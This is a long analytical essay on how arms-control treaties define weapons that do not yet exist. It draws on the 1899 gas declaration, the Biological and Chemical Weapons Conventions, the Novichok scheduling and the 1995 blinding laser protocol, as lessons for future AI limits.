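# Drafting treaty definitions for capabilities that do not exist yet

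## What a treaty definition has to do

Arms control treaties and export control regimes limit what states may build, keep, sell or use. Each depends on a scope definition, which sets out the objects or activities its obligations cover. Drafters usually define things that already exist, such as warships or landmines. Occasionally they have had to define a weapon that no army had fielded or a technology that nobody had built, and governments that want limits on future artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem. One early attempt, on poison gas, failed within sixteen years.

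### The gas declaration of 1899

On 29 July 1899 delegates to the first Hague Peace Conference adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. In its one substantive sentence, the parties agree not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a shell in service, but the idea of gas as a weapon was old. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, records that in 1846 a British government committee rejected Admiral Cochrane's plan to drive troops out of forts with sulphur dioxide. Cochrane meant to burn sulphur and let the wind carry the gas.

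On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened storage cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas across no man's land, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes. The historian Simon Jones puts the quantity at 150 tonnes. The attack fell outside the declaration, which covered only projectiles, because the cylinders stayed in the trench. The declaration also applied only to projectiles whose "sole object" was spreading gas, and Germany had already used that gap. In October 1914 its gunners fired shells that released an irritant but also scattered shrapnel. Jones judges that this, too, technically kept within the agreement.

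Germany's legal case after Ypres rested on the word "projectile", since the gas had come from canisters. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, calls this argument hair-splitting. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, told the House of Lords on 28 April that Germany had broken its pledge, and in the press report *Asphyxiating Gases* he quotes the declaration without the word "sole". The omission is partly excusable, because Britain's own published accession, in the UK Treaty Series (1907), also leaves the word out, although the authentic French text has *but unique* ("sole object"). Three weeks later a member of the Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, the junior war minister, conceded that the actual terms covered only projectiles, but said that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of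 the prohibition" and that the means did not matter (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1915).

Each side also accused the other of starting gas warfare. Payne (2012), in *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*, reports German claims that the French army had 30,000 gas shells when war broke out and had fired gas projectiles on several sectors between 13 and 15 April 1915. This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about canisters, because a state pleads reprisal to excuse an act that would otherwise be unlawful. SIPRI takes the pleas as a sign that both sides already thought gas warfare illegal. The Hague Regulations supported that belief with an older and broader ban on poison and poisoned weapons, and in 1918 military representatives of six Allied and associated powers declared that this ban covered gas.

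The Hague delegates wrote a more open definition on the same day as the gas declaration. *Declaration (IV,1)* barred armies from launching explosives or projectiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to cover the aeroplane, four years before one flew. States accepted that wording for only five years. The gas declaration had no time limit, but it did not extend to similar new methods. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles and then the Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the means of delivery from the definition and condemned the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

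### Four jobs

A scope definition has to be acceptable to the states it would bind, because a state that dislikes the wording can stay out. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The word "sole" exempted ordinary high-explosive shells, which also give off noxious fumes when they burst. The Boers complained of the fumes from British shells in the war that began that autumn. Without the exemption the declaration would have failed, because no great power would have given up its artillery to be rid of gas.

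A treaty definition also has to tell the parties what to stop. The 1899 text did this well enough, because a gunner knew what a gas shell was. Other states have to be able to check compliance, which was harder. An enemy could open a captured shell and see what it held, but the word "object" in the text referred to what the makers wanted the shell to do. The definition also has to last, and the 1899 definition did not.

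Gaps in a treaty definition matter because whatever the definition misses stays lawful unless another rule forbids it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, refused to presume restrictions on states' freedom. Lawyers have since read the case to mean that states may do whatever no rule forbids. A government with a new weapon therefore has a strong reason to read the definition narrowly.

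### Proxies, rules and standards

The 1899 delegates were concerned about men choking, but they wrote about shells. A shell filled with gas was their proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the drafters care about, and almost every definition relies on one. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, examines how proxies fail, using two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things the drafters had no reason to restrict, and under-inclusive when it misses things they meant to restrict.

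A rule can be worth having even if it is overinclusive or underinclusive. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. The alternative is an open standard, "drive safely", which fits the purpose exactly but leaves drivers and police officers to argue about every case. A precise rule settles most cases in advance, but settles some of them wrongly. The Institute uses "misspecification" only for rules whose proxy has stopped serving its purpose, usually because of careless drafting or an unforeseen technical change.

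*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its treaty example from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties undertook not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Soon after the signing, it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to field a system that would send a warhead along an orbital path and bring it down before it completed a circuit. On the paper's reading, an object that has not completed a circuit is not in orbit, so the weapon did not violate the treaty, even though it could approach the United States from outside the cover of its early-warning radars. The United States extended its warning systems. In 1979 the Soviet Union signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, which banned these fractional orbital missiles by name but never entered into force.

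Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, in the first American law on driverless cars. Legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this covered the automatic collision avoidance already fitted to ordinary new cars, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write a longer definition. A single legislature can do that fairly quickly, but treaty parties have to renegotiate, and a state that benefits from the defect has no reason to help. The Institute recommends frequent review, rapid updating and a statement of purpose in the text itself. The first two are harder to do with a treaty. A statement of purpose is the easiest of the three to adopt, though the Institute concedes that there is little empirical evidence on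 whether purpose clauses work.

Open wording also comes in different kinds. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) separates vague terms, whose boundaries are unclear, from general terms, which name a wide category. A park rule that banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would not have applied to the motor car a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have covered it without amendment. Canfil argues that vagueness leads to disputes when something new appears, while generality encourages readers to treat the new thing as covered.

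To test this, he recruited 450 people with legal training through American law schools and had them write advisory briefs on an imaginary Orbital Convention that capped each country's "restricted" satellites. He randomly varied whether the definition was specific or loosely worded, whether the satellite differed from earlier ones in familiar ways or flew an orbit the drafters had not foreseen, and whether the client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite. Under the specific text, the lawyers restricted the familiar satellite but not the unfamiliar one, an effect Canfil puts at 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. Under the loose text they tended to restrict both, and working for the inventor made no significant difference. Because the loose version mixed general terms with vague ones, the experiment cannot show by itself that generality was the reason the loose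 wording held up. The case was also hypothetical, so no one's security depended on the answer.

### How meaning changes after signature

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. The International Court of Justice applies these rules as customary law, so they also bind states that never joined the Convention. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement.

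In 1915, Germany relied on the ordinary meaning of "projectile" and Tennant relied on the treaty's purpose. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention uses both and does not rank them, but purpose mainly helps a reader choose among meanings that the words can bear, and no ordinary meaning of "projectile" includes a cylinder sitting in a trench. Tennant had the better account of why the delegates wrote the sentence, but he had already conceded the point about its text.

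Words that can take on a new meaning fare better, as the Court's 2009 judgment in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* shows. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation *con objetos de comercio* on part of the San Juan river, which belongs to Nicaragua. The Court read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and held that commerce included carrying tourists. The Court presumes that parties intended a term's meaning to evolve when the term is generic, they must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, and they concluded the treaty for a very long time.

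The generic term in the 1899 sentence, "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", covered phosgene shells without amendment when armies began to fire them. The more specific term, "projectiles", could not cover a new method of delivery.

Few arms treaties come before a court, so in practice the parties argue over the meaning among themselves. The longest such argument about gas concerned the Geneva Protocol, which does not mention tear gas. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new and much stronger tear gases in combat. The United States had not yet ratified the Protocol but wanted to. According to Canfil, an internal government review in August 1969 found that the balance of opinion probably favoured the wide reading, under which the Protocol covered tear gas, and that only Australia and Portugal would openly back the narrow one. That December the United Nations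 General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for the wide reading, but 36 states abstained, so the vote fell well short of an agreement among all the parties. In 1975 President Ford renounced most battlefield uses of tear gas as national policy, without conceding the legal point, and the United States ratified. Canfil credits the breadth of the wording for this outcome, and the case supports him, though Washington's wish to join the treaty gave the other parties unusual leverage.

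### Three degrees of "does not exist yet"

How much drafters can know about a capability depends on how far off it is. It may exist as a prototype that no army has fielded, as blinding lasers did when states banned them in 1995. It may already be practised crudely, as weather modification was when states drafted the environmental modification convention (ENMOD) in the 1970s. Or it may only be imagined, like the missile defences "based on other physical principles" that American and Soviet negotiators provided for in 1972.

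Most of the precedents belong to the first two groups, where drafters had a device to inspect or a practice to describe. Gas in 1899 was close to these groups, since chemists knew the substances and inventors had proposed the weapons. But the delegates still guessed wrong about how it would reach the enemy. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, belongs with the things only imagined, where drafters have the least experience to draw on.

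### Six devices and four questions

Drafters have met these difficulties with six devices, often in combination.

- Purpose: a general purpose criterion, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, bans every item of a broad kind unless permitted purposes justify its type and quantity.
- Design: a design test covers an item because of what its makers designed it to do.
- Effect: an effects threshold applies only if the result reaches a stated extent, duration or severity.
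- Number: a numerical threshold applies above a stated quantity, such as a missile's range or the computing power that goes into training an AI model.
- List: a control list itemises the goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence, often with a catch-all clause for unlisted items that an exporter knows, or learns from the government, are going to a forbidden use or user.
- Future inventions: a consultation clause commits the parties to discuss limits if a new kind of weapon appears, and so puts off the definition until there is something to define.

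The gas declaration already mixed two of these. "Sole object" is a design test, and "projectiles" is in effect a list with one entry.

Four questions apply to each device:

1. Does it catch the target?
2. Does it catch too much?
3. Can others check it?
4. Does it survive technical change?

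## Definition by purpose: biological and chemical weapons

The 1899 Hague ban described a specific device, and it failed when an army used a different one. The diplomats who wrote the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1971 relied on a general purpose criterion, which bans every germ and toxin that a state cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, and said little about devices. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, uses the same criterion and adds lists of named chemicals. The parties have never amended either convention's definition.

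### Article I, phrase by phrase

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or the equipment for using them. The jurist Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, reads "never in any circumstances" as giving up reciprocity, so a state attacked with biological weapons gains no right to make its own. Many states had kept a right to retaliate in kind when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

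The clause on agents begins with "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins", and the convention defines none of these words. Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as ricin. Unlike germs, they do not multiply, and a 1969 British government statement, in UK Parliament's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, still classed them as chemicals. The next phrase, "whatever their origin or method of production", covers ricin from a laboratory synthesiser as well as ricin from a castor bean.

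Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It names two such purposes, "prophylactic" (preventing disease) and "protective" (defending against attack), and covers the rest with the phrase "other peaceful purposes", which the treaty does not define. Type and quantity are separate tests, so a vaccine maker can justify a flask of anthrax bacteria but not a tonne of dried spores of the same type.

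Under the clause on agents, a state is in breach if it cannot justify what it holds. The clause does not mention intention, although commentators often call the definition intent-based. A government that cannot justify a tonne of dried spores is in breach even if nobody can prove what it intended to do with them.

The clause on equipment instead applies a design test, with no exception for protective work. It covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Tuzmukhamedov notes that "hostile purposes" also includes violence below the level of war, such as riots. States disagreed early on about the word "designed". When Switzerland ratified, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items fell under the clause. The International Committee of the Red Cross recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the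 United States objected, saying that the clause covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them to be capable of the prohibited use. The Committee comments that few items would meet these criteria.

Article I does not rely on a list, and the broad term "biological agents" causes few problems. A brewery holds yeast, a biological agent, in bulk, but brewing justifies both the type and the quantity. A list of dangerous organisms would have needed the same test of justification, because vaccine makers and hospitals work with the most dangerous ones. Hungary gave another reason not to use a list in 1968, when Malta wanted a United Nations study to go into more detail about particular weapons. According to SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), the Hungarian delegate replied that supporters of germ warfare would welcome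 a specification, since it would omit any weapon they had kept secret.

Leaving "biological agent" undefined has left room to dispute whether the convention covers insects. Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in 1996. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) reports that when the parties discussed the charge, Denmark and the Netherlands said the convention does not cover insects. An insect is a biological agent on any ordinary reading, and British drafts of 1969 referred to agents that cause disease "by infection or infestation", which fits insects well. But the negotiators removed that phrase for reasons unconnected with insects.

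### From the British paper to the 1971 text

Britain opened the negotiation on 6 August 1968 with a working paper. In it, Britain argued that the Geneva Protocol's word "bacteriological" did not cover all microbes, and proposed a separate treaty on germ warfare. Britain admitted that the main difficulty was that doctors and vets need the same organisms an attacker would use, and that anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply in makeshift facilities. The ban on production therefore had to depend on something other than the organism. Britain offered three possibilities: a scale of production with no peaceful justification, production for hostile purposes, or quantities incompatible with a promise never to wage germ warfare. SIPRI's record shows how the first of these became Article I.

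| Date and draft | Wording on agents | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968, British paper | "on a scale which had no independent peaceful justification" | Starting point |
| July 1969, British draft | "no independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes" | Adds types to quantities |
| August 1970, revised British draft | "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | Drops "independent"; adds toxins |
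| April 1971, Soviet bloc draft | "not designed for the prevention of disease or for other peaceful purposes" | Replaces justification with design |
| 5 August 1971, identical American and Soviet drafts | "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | Restores the British test |
| 28 September 1971, final draft | "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Adds "protective" and the phrase on origin |

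The Netherlands found the word "independent" confusing, and Britain dropped it. The Dutch also wanted to exempt only "prophylactic or protective purposes", but Britain refused because this would have ruled out legitimate civilian work. The United States asked Britain to add toxins to the ban and to delete "by infection or infestation", so that the ban would be defined by the agents and not by how they cause disease.

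In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival treaty, which also covered chemical weapons and banned "weapons" without defining them. Britain and the United States objected that a state could then produce agents in bulk without violating the treaty until it loaded them into munitions. Article I therefore bans the agents themselves as well as the weapons. The Soviet bloc reversed its position in March 1971 and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Its draft followed the British one closely but exempted agents "designed" for peaceful uses. The word fit natural pathogens such as anthrax poorly, since nobody designed them, and the wording lasted four months.

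Late additions came from states outside the two blocs. Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) proposed the phrase "never in any circumstances" to make it almost impossible for states to attach reservations. Sweden asked that the treaty cover all toxins of military use, natural or synthetic, and the September draft included the words about origin and method of production.

The Biological Weapons Convention omitted two provisions of the British draft. One was an express ban on using germ weapons, which the Soviet bloc thought the Geneva Protocol already provided. Review conferences have since filled that gap by declaring that any use without a peaceful purpose violates Article I. The other was a ban on research "aimed at production" of forbidden agents, and nothing has replaced it. Article I forbids a state to "develop" such agents but does not mention research. Nicholas Sims, a scholar quoted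 in the University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), suggested that a review conference could interpret Article I as including the British wording on research. He conceded that nobody could say exactly where a line of research becomes forbidden, but thought the change would shift the burden of proof to the researcher.

The treaty's breadth was easier to accept because it came without inspectors. Britain said that inspection would be too intrusive for many states to allow and would still not rule out secret production. The Soviet bloc said that inspection would take "a controller in every pharmacy, drug store, garage". Governments also thought they were giving up little. The United States had already renounced its germ weapons in 1969, and Sweden complained that the treaty covered only weapons the military judged insignificant. SIPRI concluded that arguments about verification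 had blocked a chemical treaty but faded once the powers had decided to do without germ weapons.

### How review conferences kept Article I current

Article XII provided for a conference after five years to review the treaty in light of new science, and the parties have held one roughly every five years since. Before the first conference, in 1980, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote a joint paper on the new technique of recombinant DNA. They doubted that engineered germs would offer "compelling new motives for illegal production or military use". Sweden was less confident, but the conference declared that Article I had proved "sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments.

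By 1986 Britain had changed its mind and told the second conference that genetic engineering had more potential than had perhaps been evident in 1980. That conference declared that the convention covers "all natural or artificially created microbial or other biological agents or toxins". In Article I, the phrase about origin follows "toxins" and most naturally applies only to them, as the Swedish request suggests. The 1986 declaration applied it to germs too. An engineered bacterium is still a microbe, so the treaty would probably have covered it anyway, but after 1986 a party would have had to contradict its own declaration to argue otherwise.

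The 1991 conference added "altered" agents, and the 1996 conference added their "components" and mentioned genome studies. Each time the delegates also named the sciences that worried them, so the commentary began to include a list, which the treaty itself had avoided. *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) describes a 2001 workshop in Prague where experts tried to update the wording. They added neuroscience, bioinformatics, proteome studies and biological pest control, then realised that an ever longer list was impracticable and preferred the broad term "life sciences".

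The 2006 review conference likewise declared that the ban covers every advance in the life sciences and in any other science relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Netherlands had warned the conference that tiny machines built of DNA and protein might one day imitate a toxin, and might be so artificial that they fell outside the convention. Because the parties adopt such declarations by consensus, the declarations are good evidence of the parties' later agreement, which anyone interpreting the treaty must consider.

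### The Chemical Weapons Convention: one criterion and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention builds on the biological text with a fuller definition. It defines chemical weapons as "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". Unlike the biological text, this definition uses the word "intended", and the convention gives a complete list of permitted purposes: industry, research, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

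Chlorine, whose use at Ypres the 1899 declaration did not cover, shows the difference. Water companies lawfully hold it by the tonne. In the Syrian civil war, helicopters dropped cylinders of it on towns, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, confirmed its use as a weapon. Chlorine appears on none of the convention's lists, but the convention still prohibited these attacks because they served no permitted purpose.

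The lists, called schedules, also guide inspectors on where to look. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of them in all, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses, many of them precursors. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, such as phosgene. Plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts must declare them and admit inspectors. In *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology*, Bertha (2023) stresses that the schedules are neither a definition nor an exhaustive list of chemical weapons, and adds that they reflect the requirements of Cold War armies.

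### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, one of the chemists, revealed the programme in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, but the drafters did not list the agents in its schedules. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

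On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who handled a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, died that July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Novichok was not on the convention's schedules, but it had been a chemical weapon since the convention took effect in 1997, because it is a toxic chemical and assassination is not a permitted purpose. A state that held it as a weapon already had to declare and destroy it. But the one-tonne limit and routine inspections for Schedule 1 did not apply, so a laboratory making it for supposedly defensive research had much less to report.

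States can change a schedule without amending the treaty. A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council recommends acceptance or rejection. If the Council recommends acceptance and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the question goes to the annual Conference of the States Parties. Approved changes normally take effect after 180 days.

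In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents, and Russia followed with its own list. The Council recommended the three-country proposal in January 2019 but could not agree on the Russian one. Russia did not accept the outcome, and the matter went to the Conference, which adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, after Russia had trimmed its list. The new entries, the first chemicals the parties had added to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020, twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack.

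Ten weeks after the updated list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled two of the new Schedule 1 entries but was not on the list. The purpose criterion still covered it, as it had covered the agent used in Salisbury.

### Four hard cases

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows an army laboratory to keep a few grams of anthrax spores for testing vaccines and masks, because the purpose is protective and the amount is small. The rule is harder to apply when the laboratory wants to prepare for germs that an enemy might have engineered, because its scientists may have to engineer those germs themselves. SIPRI noted in 1971 that Britain had not made clear whether the defensive exception allowed a state to develop new agents.

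In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, and that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. Officials disagreed about whether the bomblet was lawful. Under the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the strain is easier to defend than the bomblet, because the clause on agents has an exception for protective purposes and the clause on equipment does not. A defender of the bomblet therefore has to argue that the copy was not designed for hostile use. That argument is reasonable, but any state with a hidden weapons programme could make it too.

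Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has built, would reverse both. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought making one was at least a decade away and urged that nobody do it. At meetings in 2025 researchers argued over how many of the steps towards one, such as building a mirror ribosome, they should also give up.

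Bijl and colleagues (2025) say that mirror biology falls within the convention whenever someone uses it for hostile purposes, because it still relies on biological agents. This seems right, and it is impressive for a text from 1971. But the scientists who raised the alarm were worried about accidents as well as attacks. A company that built a mirror bacterium to make long-lasting drugs would have a peaceful purpose, and perhaps a sufficient justification. A definition based on purpose therefore covers too little if the organism itself is dangerous. The word "types" may offer a way around this. A review conference could declare, though none has, that no peaceful purpose justifies a self-replicating mirror organism in any quantity, and the existing text would then ban it.

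In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the anaesthetic fentanyl before they stormed the building, and more than 120 hostages died from its effects. These drugs are toxic chemicals under the convention, whose definition includes chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation". However, Russia was dealing with a crime on its own territory, and the convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. Bertha describes incapacitants for law enforcement as outside the ban. The opposing view is that the convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose, and it is hard to call a dose consistent with policing when it kills about one hostage in seven.

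In December 2021 the OPCW's Conference adopted an understanding that aerosol use of drugs acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. Like the 1969 United Nations vote on tear gas, it shows what most states think but is not an agreement among all the parties. The weakness is in the exemption for law enforcement, a term the drafters left undefined although they defined toxic chemicals with great care.

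The Biological Weapons Convention has no law enforcement exemption, which could matter for incapacitating agents that are also toxins. But Hart and Trapp (2011) warn in *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons* that coverage by both this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention can lead states to decline to act under either.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments chosen to hold the convention's official documents. In the early 1970s its leaders enlarged their germ weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In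 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that it existed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme violated Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention under any reading. According to Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second in command, the programme produced anthrax and smallpox by the tonne, and no peaceful purpose justifies such amounts. The definition fully covered the programme but did not stop it. The Soviet Union signed the 1980 joint paper, which expressed doubts about engineered germs, while Soviet laboratories were trying to engineer them.

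Soviet planners also kept factories ready to start mass production when war approached. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers such factories badly, because it names agents and the equipment for using them but not the plants for making them. A party could call an idle plant part of a vaccine industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention closed this gap for chemical weapons by defining production facilities and requiring states to destroy or convert them.

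### Can an inspector see a purpose?

Hart and Trapp call the criterion the mechanism by which the convention covers new discoveries and novel agents. Bijl and colleagues describe the definition as future-proof and apply it without difficulty to gene editing, automated laboratories and AI-designed pathogens. They are largely right about scope. In more than fifty years, the serious disputes about coverage have concerned insects and police chemicals, neither of which was new science.

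Critics reply that inspectors cannot observe purpose. The same fermenter can grow vaccine strains or weapons, and the same aerosol chamber can test a mask or a bomb filling. Bijl and colleagues accept this criticism too, and call the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's critical weakness. The ambiguity helps states that accuse others as well as states that cheat. In 2022 Russia alleged that laboratories in Ukraine were part of an American-backed weapons programme and asked the Security Council to investigate under the convention, but only China voted with it.

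Britain's answer to the critics during the negotiations was that investigators would establish which types of agent a laboratory was producing and in what quantities. They would report the state's justification without looking for a purpose themselves, and the Security Council and the other parties would judge whether that justification was good enough. This fits the wording of Article I, which treats "justification" as something a government must supply. The procedure was weak, because investigators could enter only if the accused state let them in, and any permanent member of the Council could veto the investigation.

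From 1995 to 2001 the parties to the BWC tried to negotiate a protocol in the Ad Hoc Group that would add declarations and visits. The group's drafts show how hard it was to make the purpose criterion more precise. Bracketed text, which was not yet agreed, would have limited forbidden equipment to items "loaded with" agents or with "special design features" for loading them. Another draft required states to declare their defensive work, but delegates could not agree whether that meant activities "for the direct purpose of protecting" people or activities "to directly protect" them. Russia wanted agreed definitions and threshold quantities. Western delegations feared that any amount below a threshold would come to look lawful, which would have damaged the criterion. In 2001 the United States rejected the whole protocol. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms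 control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025).

The INTENT framework, which Bijl and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to avoid the question of intent. Assessors would score a laboratory on the four indicators in the framework's name, which are technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. They would check, for instance, whether it holds dangerous agents without need, has a working biosafety committee, vets its staff and opens its protocols to review. The average score would place the laboratory in one of four tiers, from Tier 1, which is compliant, to Tier 4, which means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence and could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope governments will accept a grade more easily than a verdict because it is less insulting.

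They concede that states would have to agree on what counts as "sufficient oversight", that poorer countries would need help to reach the standard, and that the convention has no trained auditors. They also concede that mixing safety with security may blur the difference between an accident and a violation.

Another weakness is that the indicators are proxies for purpose, so a well-run weapons programme could score well on many of them. Biopreparat's institutes had senior scientists in charge, strict vetting and a plausible civilian mission. An underfunded hospital laboratory might have none of these and score worse. Transparency is the indicator most likely to separate the two, but averaging it with the others dilutes it. A rule that put any facility refusing access straight into Tier 4 would work better, though it would bring back the accusation that the tiers were meant to soften.

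## Definition by design: blinding laser weapons

A design test, like the one the Biological Weapons Convention applies to equipment, relies on evidence that inspectors can gather by taking a weapon apart, measuring its output and reading the manual, whereas they cannot see a weapon's purpose.

The most closely argued example is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states adopted in Vienna in October 1995. At the time, armies had prototypes of these lasers and one Chinese company was advertising a model, but no country was known to have fielded them in significant numbers. It is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that puts its rules on each weapon in a separate protocol so that states can add new ones.

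### What each phrase covers

Article 1 of Protocol IV forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness" in people with "unenhanced vision", whether as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions". Delegates argued most about the word "specifically". Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at the talks, describes the dispute in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The American delegation said that a weapon met the test even if blinding was only one of its functions. The British preferred "primarily", and the French took the word to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a second use. The ICRC urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did. "Specifically" still excludes a weapon that blinds only as a by-product,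 even if its makers foresaw that it would.

Article 4 defines "permanent blindness" as a loss of vision that is irreversible, uncorrectable and "seriously disabling", which excludes temporary dazzle. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet.

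The delegates knew that this visual acuity threshold was a poor measure of laser injuries. Professor Marshall, a specialist in such injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that acuity measures blur, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. A soldier who loses most of his side vision may still read an eye chart, and a soldier blinded in one eye can pass a test taken with both eyes open. Marshall recommended a descriptive definition with no number. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed one.

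"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It leaves out anyone looking through binoculars or a gunsight. The American delegation said it wanted the phrase to exclude lasers that counter optical systems.

Article 1 also bans the transfer of blinding lasers, to states or to anyone else, but not their development, production or storage. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification measures, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria argued for the transfer ban because a party could otherwise supply the weapons to a state outside the protocol.

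Articles 2 and 3 deal with lasers that can blind but were not designed to. Article 2 requires "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment.

### From the 1986 resolution to the Vienna text

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland brought the international Red Cross conference a draft resolution that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

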